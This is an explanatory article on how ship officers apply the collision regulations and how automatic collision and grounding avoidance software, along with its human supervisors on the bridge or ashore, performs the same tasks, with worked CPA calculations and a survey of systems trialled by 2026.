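# Human supervision of automatic collision and grounding avoidance on ships

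## How officers avoid collisions and groundings today

Automatic collision and grounding avoidance uses software to keep a ship clear of other vessels and of water too shallow for it. The software takes in data from the ship's sensors and charts, identifies hazards, chooses a manoeuvre and can steer the ship through it. A person on board or ashore monitors the software and takes over if it errs. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control.

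The supervisor may work on the ship's bridge or in a remote operations centre, a control room away from the ship where people monitor or steer one or more ships. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) describes the purpose of these centres as providing support from shore at a level of safety equal to or better than that of conventional ships.

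On a conventional ship, avoiding collisions and groundings falls to the officer of the watch, the deck officer in charge of navigation for a given period on the master's behalf. The officer has many instruments but personally judges the danger, chooses the manoeuvre and gives the helm order. Officers use quite different methods to avoid moving ships and the fixed seabed.

### The rules of the road

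The *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972 (COLREGs)* is the single international code for encounters between ships. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted it on 20 October 1972, and it came into force on 15 July 1977. Sailors in training often memorise its 41 rules word for word, according to *Autonomous ships and the collision avoidance regulations* (Hannaford, Maes and Van Hassel, 2022). The full text is in *Navigation Rules* (2026), published by NOAA, the US government's ocean agency. Rules 4 to 10 apply in any visibility, Rules 11 to 18 apply only between vessels in sight of one another, and Rule 19 applies when vessels cannot see each other in or near fog, heavy rain or similar conditions.

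One encounter illustrates the rules. A ship is heading north at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour) in open water on a clear day. A second ship, four nautical miles to the north-east (a bearing of 045 degrees), is heading west at the same speed. Both are ordinary ships under engine power.

The officer should know about the second ship well before it gets that close. Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times, by sight, hearing and "all available means", to fully assess the situation. (Whether cameras and microphones can fulfil that duty is legally disputed.) On a modern bridge, the available means include radar, which measures the range and bearing of objects that return an echo; the automatic identification system (AIS), over which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed; and the electronic chart, which shows the ship's own position relative to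 the coast and the water depths.

All of these have gaps. A small boat, for example, may return a weak radar echo and carry no AIS. People prefer to rely on what they see, which can help or mislead them. Porathe (2019), in *Safety of autonomous shipping*, points out that the view from the bridge already matches the officer's standpoint, whereas the officer has to mentally rotate a radar or chart picture to match the scene outside.

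Rule 6 requires a ship to proceed at all times at a safe speed, so that it can take effective action to avoid a collision and stop within a distance that suits the conditions. The rule gives no figure in knots but lists what the officer must weigh: visibility, traffic density, the ship's stopping distance and turning ability, wind, sea and current, nearby hazards, draught relative to the depth of water, and the limitations of the radar.

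The officer must next judge whether the two ships are at risk of colliding. The oldest test needs only a compass. Under Rule 7, the officer must assume a risk of collision if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel "does not appreciably change", or if there is any doubt. In the example, the second ship stays on 045 degrees while its range falls from four miles to three and then to two. Under the same rule, a risk may remain even when the bearing visibly changes, particularly at close range or with a very large ship or a tow. The bearing of a long ship's bow, for instance, can draw steadily ahead while the stern is still moving towards the point of impact. The officer must also use radar properly, systematically plot what it detects, and avoid assumptions based on "scanty information".

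### How close, and how soon

Radar plotting puts numbers on the same judgement. CPA is the distance at the closest point of approach between two ships, and TCPA is the time left until they reach it. Both follow from the other ship's position and velocity relative to one's own. Write **p** for the target's position minus own ship's position, and **v** for the target's velocity minus own ship's velocity. If neither ship alters course or speed, the square of the distance between them after a time *t* is

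$$D(t)^2 = \|\mathbf{p}\|^2 + 2t\,(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{v}) + t^2\|\mathbf{v}\|^2$$

This is a parabola in *t*, and its lowest point gives the two measures, in the form found in *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach* (2026):

$$\text{TCPA} = -\frac{\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|^2} \qquad\qquad \text{CPA} = \frac{|\mathbf{v}\times\mathbf{p}|}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

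In two dimensions the cross product is the number $v_x p_y - v_y p_x$. A negative TCPA means the ships have already passed their closest point. If they have the same course and speed, **v** is zero and the distance between them never changes, so the present distance is the CPA and the TCPA is zero by convention.

In the example, the coordinates are miles east and miles north. The target lies at **p** = (2.83, 2.83). Its velocity is (−12, 0) and own ship's is (0, 12), so **v** = (−12, −12). The dot product is −67.9 and the squared relative speed is 288, which gives a TCPA of 0.236 hours, or about 14.1 minutes. The cross product is zero, so the CPA is also zero, and the ships will collide at that time if both keep their present course and speed.

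A radar with automatic plotting tracks each echo, does this calculation and displays the result, and the officer sets the limits below which a target counts as a threat. *Approach Parameters in Marine Navigation* (Lenart, 2017) lists the assumptions behind the figures, which the officer has to keep in mind: every other ship holds its course and speed, and each ship is a point with no length. A closest point of approach (CPA) of a tenth of a mile, about 185 metres, is therefore little assurance that two 300-metre ships will miss each other. A ship in a slow turn also makes the display wrong from one minute to the next. Porathe describes a ferry that was turning gradually away from its usual line across the English Channel in 1972, in an accident he attributes to misread intentions.

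### Who gives way

Once the officer has established that there is a risk of collision, they work out which rule applies. A ship coming up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam (the line at right angles to its keel) is overtaking, and under Rule 13 it must keep clear until it is finally past. If two power-driven ships meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses, Rule 14 requires both to turn to starboard so that they pass port side to port side. If the courses of two power-driven ships cross, under Rule 15 the ship that has the other on its starboard side must keep clear and should avoid crossing ahead of the other.

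In this example, own ship and a target ship are crossing. The target is 45 degrees on own ship's starboard bow, so own ship is the give-way vessel and must keep clear. The target is the stand-on vessel and must at first hold its course and speed.

The other vessel's type can change which ship must give way. Under Rule 18, a power-driven ship keeps out of the way of a vessel that has lost the ability to manoeuvre, one whose work restricts its manoeuvring (such as a cable layer or dredger), one engaged in fishing, and one under sail. If a trawler with its nets down is crossing from port, own ship must give way, even though Rule 15 alone would make own ship the stand-on vessel. The officer therefore needs to identify the vessel behind a radar echo, from its lights, day signals or AIS message, before deciding which ship must give way.

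By now the officer has what researchers call situation awareness, which they divide into three levels: perceiving what is around the ship, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. In this example, the officer perceives a ship bearing 045 degrees at four miles, understands that it is a crossing vessel to which own ship must give way, and predicts a collision in 14 minutes unless one of the ships changes course or speed.

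### The manoeuvre

Rule 16 requires the give-way vessel to take "early and substantial action". Under Rule 8, any avoiding action should be positive, taken in ample time and consistent with good seamanship. The officer should make an alteration large enough for the other ship to notice by eye or on radar, rather than a series of small ones. The alteration must result in a safe passing distance without creating a new close encounter with a third ship.

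Suppose own ship turns 40 degrees to starboard at once. Its velocity becomes (7.71, 9.19), the relative velocity becomes (−19.71, −9.19), and the formulas give a CPA of about 1.37 miles after 10.4 minutes, with own ship passing behind the target. The calculation treats the turn as instantaneous, but a real ship takes time to turn.

Because the two ships have equal speeds, the line of relative motion swings through half the angle of the turn. If the ships are *R* miles apart when one turns by θ degrees, the CPA is *R* sin(θ/2) miles. Turning "early" (at a larger *R*) and making a "substantial" turn (a larger θ) both increase the CPA.

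| Turn to starboard | CPA, turning at 4 miles | CPA, turning at 2 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.35 miles | 0.17 miles |
| 20° | 0.69 miles | 0.35 miles |
| 40° | 1.37 miles | 0.68 miles |
| 60° | 2.00 miles | 1.00 mile |

The two columns are seven minutes apart, and that delay halves the passing distance. Lenart recommends moving the other ship's relative position forward by the time needed for calculation, decision and execution, and then calculating from there. With a two-minute allowance, the 40-degree turn in the example gives a passing distance of 1.17 miles instead of 1.37.

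The rules don't specify whether a CPA of 1.37 miles is enough. Porathe quotes a guideline from the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, that officers should aim for a CPA of 2 miles in the open sea and 1 mile in restricted waters. By that guideline, the 40-degree turn is enough in restricted waters but not in the open sea. There, the officer would need to turn 60 degrees at this range, or start the 40-degree turn when the ships were still nearly six miles apart.

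After the officer turns, Rule 8 requires a careful check on the effect of the action until the other ship is "finally past and clear". In practice, the officer checks that the bearing is now changing and that the CPA is increasing towards the expected value. If the CPA isn't increasing as expected, the most likely reasons are that the turn was too small or that the other ship has also changed course or speed.

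### The view from the other bridge

The officer on the westbound ship, the stand-on vessel, must at first keep course and speed under Rule 17, because the give-way vessel plans its manoeuvre around them. The stand-on vessel may act on its own as soon as it becomes apparent that the other is not taking proper action. It must act once the ships are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone. Rule 17 gives no distance or time for moving from one of these three phases to the next.

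In the middle phase, a power-driven stand-on vessel that decides to act in a crossing should not, if circumstances allow, turn to port for a ship on its own port side. In the example, suppose own ship makes its 40-degree turn to starboard just as the westbound officer loses patience and turns 40 degrees to port. The two turns cancel and the CPA goes back to zero. Because the ships are now closing faster, they meet in 10 minutes instead of 14.

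Rule 19 applies when ships in or near restricted visibility, such as fog, cannot see one another. Under this rule, no ship is the stand-on vessel. Each ship that detects another by radar alone must work out whether a close encounter is developing and, if so, take avoiding action in ample time. It should avoid turning to port for a ship ahead of its beam, unless it is overtaking that ship, and avoid turning towards a ship abeam or behind. A ship that hears a fog signal apparently from ahead must slow to the lowest speed at which it can still steer, and stop if necessary, unless it has established that there is no risk of collision. If both ships in the example turned 40 degrees to starboard, as these limits would permit, they would pass about 2.6 miles apart. It can be hard to tell which rules apply. Porathe notes that fog often lies in banks, so a ship in bright sunshine may be dealing with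 another hidden inside one, and then Rule 19 applies.

### What the rules leave to judgement

Much of the important wording in the rules has no numerical definition. Officers must judge what "ample time", "early", "substantial", "safe speed", "as soon as it becomes apparent" and "if the circumstances of the case admit" mean in practice. The boundary between a head-on meeting, in which both ships turn, and a crossing, in which one keeps its course and speed, is also imprecise. Eriksen, Bitar and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17*, report that court decisions put "nearly reciprocal" courses at about 6 degrees either side of exactly opposite, but they use a wider region of 22.5 degrees for their own software. *Staying on Spec* (2026), a paper on monitoring software, uses 10 degrees either side of the bow. Under the rules, an officer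 who is unsure whether a meeting is head-on must treat it as head-on, and one who is unsure whether the ship is overtaking must assume that it is.

Rule 2 covers everything else. Under its first part, nothing excuses neglecting the rules or any precaution that "the ordinary practice of seamen" or the special circumstances of the case may require. The second part allows for special circumstances in which departing from the rules is necessary to avoid immediate danger. The officer must therefore follow the rules but depart from them in time when such circumstances arise. Porathe remarked that after an accident there is a good chance that the navigator has violated one part or the other.

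Adding figures to the COLREGs might make terms such as "early" easier to apply. Hannaford and colleagues cite a European training project with roughly 1,500 participants, which concluded that the rules are not easy to understand or apply, and other work in which experienced mariners understood them 15 per cent better than inexperienced ones. Memorising the word "early" is little help to an officer who doesn't know what it means. Yet the licensed deck officers whom Hannaford and colleagues surveyed opposed adding figures, and Porathe agrees with them. He argues that a text with figures for every case would be enormous and still incomplete, and would become outdated as ships and training change. Open wording also lets a court ask afterwards what a competent seaman would have done.

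The case against numerical limits seems stronger when more than two ships are involved. Requiring two miles between ships is reasonable in an empty ocean but impossible in the Singapore Strait, where turning for one ship can cause a close encounter with a second, whose response can cause yet another. Local habits also affect what officers expect. An officer on a fast ferry between Gothenburg and Frederikshavn told Porathe that his ship, at more than 30 knots, kept out of everybody's way whatever the rules prescribed. An officer who knows that route expects the ferry to move, but a stranger who is holding course and speed or giving way, as the rules require, may not.

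### Keeping off the bottom

Officers do most of the work of avoiding groundings before the ship sails, because rocks and shoals do not move and the chart shows most of them. They prepare a passage plan, which sets out a route from berth to berth as straight legs and turning points, with notes on tides, hazards, speeds and places that need particular care. During the voyage, they mainly confirm that the ship is on the planned route, using its satellite position and checking that position by other means, such as radar ranges and visual bearings of landmarks.

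The plan rests on clearance under the keel, the water left between the hull and the seabed:

clearance = charted depth + height of tide − draught − squat

Draught is how deep the ship sits, and squat is the extra sinking of a moving hull in shallow water. A ship with a draught of 10 metres and a squat of 0.8 metres needs 12.8 metres of water if its master wants 2 metres to spare. The officer enters a value like this in the electronic chart as the safety depth contour, the line that separates safe water from unsafe on the display and sets off an alarm if the ship is about to cross it. Charts include only certain contours, so if this one has lines at 10 and 15 metres, the display uses the 15-metre line and shades everything inside it as unsafe. A patch with a charted depth of 13 metres, under a metre of tide, would leave a passable 3.2 metres below the keel, but the display shades it the same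 way as a reef. The officer has to read the individual soundings to tell them apart. Setting the contour to 10 metres would stop the alarm for this patch, but would also remove the warning for some water that is too shallow.

Each leg of the route also has a permitted distance off track, say half a mile on either side. The planner checks the depth across this whole corridor, because wind and current push ships sideways. The electronic chart gives an alarm if the ship reaches the edge.

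Machines already share one of the officer's two tasks, avoiding groundings. An autopilot in track-following mode can steer a ship along the planned route and make the turns without the officer acknowledging each one, provided that the plan is correct and somebody has validated it for under-keel clearance. According to Porathe, the Norwegian coastal express ships navigate this way for most of the inshore route from Bergen to Kirkenes. The officer stays on the bridge to keep a lookout and deal with other vessels. Plans also change under way. The shore traffic service at Brevik in southern Norway asked ships to alter their planned routes 623 times in 2015.

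The two tasks conflict when the avoiding turn leads out of the corridor. In the crossing example, the 40-degree turn carries own ship half a mile off its track in just under four minutes, and 1.33 miles off by the time of closest approach. The officer has to look at the chart before giving the helm order, since a turn that complies with Rule 15 can put the ship aground. The COLREGs take account of this in a few places. Rule 8 recommends a change of course alone only where there is "sufficient sea room". Under Rule 18, most other vessels should avoid impeding a ship that its draught confines to a deep channel, if that ship shows the proper signals.

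If there is a shoal to starboard, the officer can slow down instead of turning. Cutting speed from 12 knots to 6 would increase the CPA in the example to 1.26 miles, nearly as much as the turn would, and keep the ship on its planned track. This calculation again assumes an instantaneous change, which is much less realistic for speed than for heading. A loaded ship takes many minutes to lose half its speed, and the officer on the other ship will notice a change of heading long before a change of speed.

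## What an automatic avoidance system does and where it falls short

An avoidance system does the job that the officer did in the crossing example. It detects the westbound ship, determines that own ship must give way, chooses a manoeuvre and steers own ship through it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sorts the functions that a machine can perform for a person into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. Designers can choose a different level of automation for each class, from fully manual to fully automatic.

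On a conventional bridge, the radar and autopilot already do much of this work, but the officer selects the manoeuvre. An avoidance system selects the manoeuvre itself and links the four functions, so each passes its results to the next without anyone having to look at them. An error in a ship's estimated position can therefore affect the steering unless a later check or the supervisor catches it.

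### Acquiring information

The system needs a list of the objects near the ship, with a position, course and speed for each. A single radar echo gives only an object's approximate position, so a tracking program estimates course and speed from successive sweeps. It predicts where each known object should appear on the next sweep, matches the new echoes to those predictions and corrects its estimates by part of the difference. Sensor fusion then merges the radar track, AIS message and camera image that seem to come from the same ship.

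Any of these steps can go wrong. The sensors may miss an object, or the tracker may treat a wave crest as one. Fusion may attach a ferry's AIS identity to the echo of a fishing boat beside it. *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements* (Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues, 2025) explains that tuning the tracker involves a compromise. Heavy smoothing steadies a noisy track but delays the response to a real turn, while a more responsive tracker passes more noise to the avoidance software.

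Small craft are still easy to miss on radar, particularly in clutter or at close range, and buoys can drift from their charted positions, according to MarineLink's *SEA.AI, Anschütz to Integrate Machine Vision into Autonomics Navigation Suite*. The two companies in that article are selling cameras with object-identification software as a remedy. But according to *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025), the usual programs for detecting objects in camera images recognise a narrow list of object types and become unreliable with anything outside their training data.

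### Analysing the encounter

The software calculates CPA and TCPA for every track and treats a ship as a hazard if both fall below set limits. It must then determine which of the COLREGs applies. Eriksen and colleagues use a state machine, a program that keeps each ship in one category, such as overtaking or head-on, until defined conditions move it to another. The software needs some record of how an encounter began because a ship's duties can continue after the ships' relative positions change. For example, a ship that began by overtaking must still keep clear when its bearing has changed so much that the encounter looks like a crossing.

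At this point, the programmer has to replace the qualitative wording of the rules with numbers. Eriksen and colleagues use 22.5 degrees as the limit for a head-on meeting, whereas Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*, use 5. Suppose a ship approaches slightly on the port bow, 15 degrees off the opposite course. Under the 22.5-degree limit, this is a head-on meeting and own ship turns to starboard, but under the 5-degree limit, own ship is the stand-on vessel in a crossing and holds its course. An officer who was unsure would have to assume a head-on meeting, but a fixed threshold makes no allowance for doubt unless the programmer adds one.

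Porathe suggests taking the numbers from AIS records of how ships behave in a particular area, including how early they turn and how much room they leave. This would capture local practice but also bad habits, and his examples include ferries whose custom is quite different from the rules.

Two other judgements need information that radar doesn't provide. To apply Rule 18, the software must determine whether an echo comes from a trawler with its nets down. To choose between Rule 19 and the rules for ships in sight of one another, it must determine how far a person could see. Porathe proposes comparing radar and camera images, since a ship that shows up on radar but not on camera may be inside a fog bank.

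### Selecting a manoeuvre

One common method works with velocities instead of positions. For each nearby ship, the software marks every course and speed of own ship that would lead to a CPA below the required distance. Plotted on a graph of possible velocities, the forbidden ones form a wedge, which engineers call a velocity obstacle. One edge of the wedge corresponds to passing ahead of the other ship and the other edge to passing behind it. Patil and colleagues use the COLREGs to select the edge, then look for the permitted velocity **u** closest to the planned velocity **u**₀:

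$$\min_{\mathbf{u}} \|\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{u}_0\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbf{n}_i\cdot(\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{b}_i)\ge 0 \ \text{ for every hazard } i$$

Here **b**ᵢ is a point on the selected edge for hazard *i*, and **n**ᵢ points away from the forbidden side. A further constraint caps the ship's speed. Uncertainty in the other ship's position or velocity widens the wedge.

In the crossing example, with a required CPA of one mile, this calculation slows own ship from 12 knots to 8.6 and turns it 14.5 degrees to starboard. The formula finds the smallest change that achieves the required CPA. This is a weakness because Rule 8 calls for an alteration that the other ship will readily notice. A programmer can correct for this by setting a minimum turn, but the rules don't specify that number either.

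In the other widespread method, the software simulates a limited set of courses and speeds, gives each a penalty for collision risk, for breaking the rules and for the effort of the manoeuvre, and picks the one with the lowest total. The software can therefore choose a manoeuvre that breaks a rule if its other penalties are low enough. Strict limits prevent this, but sometimes no manoeuvre satisfies all of them.

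### Adding a shoal to the crossing

Grounding limits make such a dead end more likely. Suppose the crossing example also has a shoal line one mile east of own ship's track and parallel to it. After a 40-degree turn to starboard, own ship moves east at 7.7 knots and reaches the shoal in about 7.8 minutes. The closest approach to the other ship would have come after 10.4 minutes, so the turn avoids the collision but runs own ship aground.

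A search over both course and speed finds alternatives. The figures below assume that every change takes effect at once.

| Speed | Turn to starboard | CPA | Time of closest approach | Distance from shoal at that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 knots | 25° | 0.87 miles | 11.6 minutes | 0.02 miles |
| 12 knots | 40° | 1.37 miles | 10.4 minutes | aground after 7.8 minutes |
| 6 knots | none | 1.26 miles | 17.0 minutes | 1.00 mile |
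| 6 knots | 20° | 1.57 miles | 14.6 minutes | 0.50 miles |
| 6 knots | 40° | 1.93 miles | 12.7 minutes | 0.18 miles |

At full speed, no starboard turn gives a closest point of approach (CPA) of one mile without crossing the shoal line. Halving the speed does, and adding a 20-degree turn increases the CPA and makes the manoeuvre easier for the other ship to notice. The software selects an option based on how its designer weighted distance from the other ship against distance from the shoal.

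Patil and colleagues call grounding prevention relatively underexplored. Their program covers each shallow area with circles and treats them as stationary obstacles. The circles extend past the edges of the shallows, so in tests on two shoals they enclosed 30 to 33 per cent more area than the shoals themselves, or 23 to 25 per cent more with a finer grid. This extra area adds a safety margin in open water, but in a narrow channel it could close a passage that the ship needs. If no velocity meets all the limits, the program stops the ship. In two simulated encounters, the ship stayed clear of the shallows and passed at least 552 metres (0.3 nautical miles) from the other vessels. This minimum is well below the one mile that the Nautical Institute suggests for restricted waters.

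Eriksen and colleagues divide the problem among three programs. One plans an energy-saving route around fixed obstacles, another adjusts it for other ships under the COLREGs, and the third handles emergencies at short range. The emergency program may manoeuvre even if own ship is the stand-on vessel, so the system can respond when a give-way vessel does nothing. It is also the backup when the other two programs' calculations fail to produce an answer. In simulation, the system avoided every collision in three scenarios, some of which included ships that ignored the rules.

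### Carrying out the manoeuvre

The system sends a course to the autopilot and a speed to the engine control, measures what the ship does and repeats the cycle. The ship may not do what the calculation assumed. If own ship takes ten minutes to slow evenly from 12 knots to 6, the CPA in the shoal example falls from 1.26 miles to about 0.82. Wind or current setting towards the shoal would use up some of the remaining room, and a steering fault could leave the ship on its old course. Better programs therefore include a model of how the ship turns and slows, though the ship's behaviour changes with loading and water depth.

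Løvoll and colleagues, most of them from DNV, a classification society that inspects and certifies ships, measured how sensor errors affect the final manoeuvre. They ran a penalty-based avoidance program through simulated encounters 1,000 times at each error level, adding random errors to the other ship's position. In a crossing, the average passing distance fell from 358 metres with perfect data to about 330 metres when the typical error reached 8 metres. In a head-on meeting, it fell only from 374 metres to about 365, even with larger errors.

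The number of course changes is more worrying than the loss of distance, because Rule 8 warns against a succession of small alterations. With perfect data, the ship changed course by more than 10 degrees about seven times in the crossing and three times in the head-on meeting. Noise increased both numbers. Løvoll and colleagues think the high count in the crossing probably reflects a weakness of the program they chose. Their simulation had no wind, waves or seabed, and the program had no grounding avoidance.

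### Signals, people and unfamiliar hazards

Officers also call each other on VHF radio to clear up doubtful situations, and sound five short blasts on the whistle when another ship's intentions are unclear. Most autonomous navigation systems can't evaluate sound signals or radio calls, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026). The IMO's MASS Code for autonomous ships does not yet set a specific standard for this ability. The gap is serious in fog, because Rule 19 can require a ship to slow down on hearing a signal ahead.

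Other ships may break the rules, sometimes for good reason. Clement, Dubromel and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Navigation Acceptability and Safety*, criticise existing programs for applying the COLREGs as fixed constraints without considering what the other navigator intends. They add that someone who knows how a ship will respond could deliberately push it off its route. Eriksen's emergency program partly addresses this criticism because it reacts when another ship fails to give way, but it reacts late, when there is less room. Porathe points out that acting very early can also confuse other ships, because a computer following traffic at long range might turn to avoid a conflict that no officer nearby has noticed.

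A flag that signals divers below, or a boat on fire, calls for more room than the vessel's size and speed would suggest, but Christensen and colleagues note that conventional avoidance software does not interpret such cues. They tested AI models that read camera images and choose one cautious manoeuvre from a set that other software has already checked for clear water. On 40 harbour scenes, the models' choices matched human judgement better than simple methods based on geometry, and the faster models answered in under 10 seconds. A ship at 12 knots covers about 60 metres in 10 seconds. The system uses only cameras, and Christensen and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

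Designers deal with the remaining cases by defining an operational envelope, the conditions under which the ship's automatic functions are designed and approved to work. Under the draft MASS Code that Christensen and colleagues quote, a ship that leaves its envelope must enter a predefined fallback state and notify the crew and operator. To do this, the ship must detect that it has left the envelope. Wind speed is easy to measure, but the ship has no sensor for a situation that nobody foresaw. The choice of fallback also depends on where the ship is. Stopping is reasonable in empty water but dangerous in a busy channel or where the current would carry the ship towards a shoal.

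In MarineLink's *Tech Talk* (2026), Kalevi Tervo of the equipment maker ABB argues that an electronic lookout is most useful when little is changing, such as in good weather on the open sea. He says human lookouts also do things that no procedure lists. Douglas Owen, a human factors consultant from the same research project, adds that a lookout may step in when the officer is distracted.

### Systems in service and on trial in 2026

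Japan has gone furthest in putting certified systems into commercial service. According to The Nippon Foundation (2026), three ships in a project led by a Japanese charity had passed government inspection and entered service by March 2026: the ferry *Olympia Dream Seto*, the container ship *Genbu* and the vehicle-carrying cargo ship *Hokuren Maru No. 2*. *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation* reports that a fourth, the container ship *Mikage*, received its certificate on 25 March. Shore centres monitor all four ships.

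The project describes its automation as equivalent to Level 4, a term from the car industry. The Nippon Foundation explains that this means a voyage without human intervention in designated waters. The ships still carry crews. NYK (2026), a Japanese shipping company, describes a two-stage inspection. After the design inspection, people must take part in every task of the navigation system. After the later inspection, the ship may operate with only its own crew aboard, without the developers. Mynavi News' *新造定期内航コンテナ船「げんぶ」、世界初・自動運転レベル4相当での商用運航を開始* (2026) reports that the inspection checks that the sensors and the program that plans avoidance routes work properly.

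A ship can have permission to use an automatic avoidance system without using it routinely. At a demonstration, the *Olympia Dream Seto* detected a ship ahead and changed its route automatically. But its operator told JST, Japan's science and technology agency, that it would make full use of the functions once the crew knew the system better.

Systems that assist a full bridge team are more common. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* reports that the South Korean company Avikus has DNV type approval for its navigation support system, which the shipbuilder HD Hyundai fits as standard on new ships. It also covers a study of leaving the bridge empty on quiet ocean passages. Avikus is starting a project with the Japanese classification society ClassNK. In *HD Hyundai Samho, Avikus and ClassNK Sign Autonomous Navigation System MOU*, from the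 same publication, Avikus's chief executive calls the project an opportunity to "objectively verify" the technology's safety and reliability, which suggests that the system was widely installed before some of its testing.

Most performance claims come from makers, including two carried by MarineLink. Anschütz, a German manufacturer, says that its avoidance system performed "excellently" in more than 250 collision scenarios in waters such as the Kiel Fjord. Robosys, a British competitor, compared its software with people in a bridge simulator and reported that the software's choices fell in the middle of the human range. This similarity may help officers accept the software, but it is weak evidence of how often the software or the people would have an accident.

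Independent testing has begun. The Dutch research institute MARIN built a simulation testbed and used it to compare two avoidance systems on safety, compliance with the COLREGs and operational performance. MARIN's *Autonomy testbed for USVs* (2026) describes the testbed as a proof of concept and a step towards certification, and gives no scores. Robosys put its software through 55 standard DNV scenarios at MARIN. MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* says that MARIN obtained scores but doesn't give them either, so a buyer can conclude very little from the word "validates" in the headline.

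Several other trials did not test avoidance. Computer Weekly's *Lloyds Register evaluates AI-based nautical navigation* describes how a Lloyd's Register assessor sailed 828 nautical miles on a container ship to evaluate Orca AI's cameras. The trial measured how many of the objects the system reported were real, how many real objects it detected, and how usable the crew found it. The car carrier *Elder Leader* has an autonomous navigation system, but its April 2026 trial in Singapore tested data exchange with the port while the master, bridge team and a pilot were present, according to MarineLink's *Car Carrier Elder Leader Trials Autonomous Nav System* (2026).

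Published scores would still need careful reading. *Safety and COLREG evaluation for marine collision avoidance algorithms* presents a method for scoring manoeuvres automatically and acknowledges that its parameters and weights reflect its authors' interpretation of the rules. Bonser, of the Australian Maritime College, argues for a standard test and proposes 80 simulator scenarios covering the open sea, coastal waters, restricted visibility and complex navigation. A common set of scenarios would let buyers compare systems, but the examiners would have to choose the angular limit for a head-on meeting. A system built around 5 degrees could lose marks in a test that used 22.5.

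## Which tasks remain when the system steers

Suppose own ship in the crossing example has an avoidance system that has passed its tests. Somebody is still on watch, on the bridge or ashore. People use "autonomous" for several arrangements between that person and the system, and the person's duties differ greatly from one to another.

### Who acts

The simplest way to tell the arrangements apart is by who navigates, wherever the people are. A person may navigate using traditional tools such as radar and the electronic chart, with or without software that gives advice. The system may instead navigate, either while a person watches it or with no human involvement.

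With decision support, the system advises the officer, who decides and acts. For example, NAVDEC, a program first proposed in 2012, plans manoeuvres for the navigator. With remote control, an operator steers the ship from a distance. The operator may have software to advise them, but the ship changes course only when they send a command.

Under supervision, the system may choose a manoeuvre and carry it out without waiting for approval, while a particular person has the job of monitoring it and the means and time to intervene. If nobody has that job, the operation is unsupervised. It is also unsupervised in practice if the person with the job has no working controls. Van de Merwe (2023) similarly notes in *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems* that displays showing what a system is doing have limited effect if the people using them cannot control it.

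Supervision differs from decision support and remote control in what the ship does if the person does nothing. In the crossing example, under decision support or remote control, own ship holds its course and the ships collide after 14.1 minutes. Under supervision, own ship makes whatever manoeuvre the system has chosen. An inattentive officer's ship therefore hits something because nobody acted, while an inattentive supervisor's ship does so because nobody noticed that the system had acted badly or failed to act.

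The same test settles the borderline case of a system that announces a manoeuvre a minute or two before making it. The officer is supervising if the system goes ahead unless the officer objects, but if it waits for the officer to press a button, it is giving decision support, even though the software has worked out the whole manoeuvre.

*Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety* describes shore operators whose responsibilities range from supervision to remote control, depending on the ship's level of autonomy, which may change during a voyage. In *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024) describe the change from supervision to control as a move between two loops. In the supervisory loop, the system has control and the person monitors it. When the person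 takes over, they enter the control loop, and the system only executes their commands.

A shore supervisor who intervenes takes remote control of the ship, quite possibly halfway through an encounter, so the job includes ship handling as well as monitoring. The UK government's *RO Role Descriptor* requires a remote operator to complete a training phase and obtain a certificate of proficiency for a given level of responsibility. Management level also requires in-service experience from an industry placement.

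### Why the IMO's four degrees don't settle it

The best-known classification comes from the IMO, which drew up four degrees of autonomy for a review of its own regulations:

1. a crewed ship with automated processes and decision support
2. a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board
3. a remotely controlled ship without seafarers on board
4. a fully autonomous ship.

The degrees in the list depend largely on where the people are, and MacKinnon, Weber and Lundh (2023) point out in *Digitalisation and automation in the shipping industry and their impacts on training* that they are not a hierarchy. Focusing on location makes sense for a review of regulations, since many existing rules assume a crew on board, but it is much less helpful for working out what the person on watch has to do.

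A supervised ship could arguably be placed in any of the four degrees. The first degree includes both a ship whose officer steers with software advice and one that steers itself while its officer watches, because both have a crew and automated processes, but the officer's job is completely different on each. The second and third degrees differ only in whether anyone is aboard, and "remotely controlled" could describe an operator with a joystick or one who monitors a system and rarely touches it. The fourth degree covers a ship that makes its own decisions, which a supervised ship also does.

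The presence of a crew on the Japanese ships now in service doesn't establish whether the seafarers are steering, supervising or doing something else while the ships cross the waters designated for automatic navigation.

In a risk study, the European Maritime Safety Agency used a two-part label to classify ships. The first part describes how much authority the system has, and the second whether qualified operators are on board. The study examined category A2-B0, in which a remote centre supervises the ship and no qualified operator is aboard.

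### What the task analyses found

The most direct study of what changes for the navigator is a task analysis that van de Merwe and colleagues published in two papers. The first, in 2022, covered navigators' roles and tasks in the move to supervision, and the second, in 2024, covered how to support the supervisor. According to the abstract of van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the work drew on the COLREGs and on observation and interviews with 11 navigators in their workplace.

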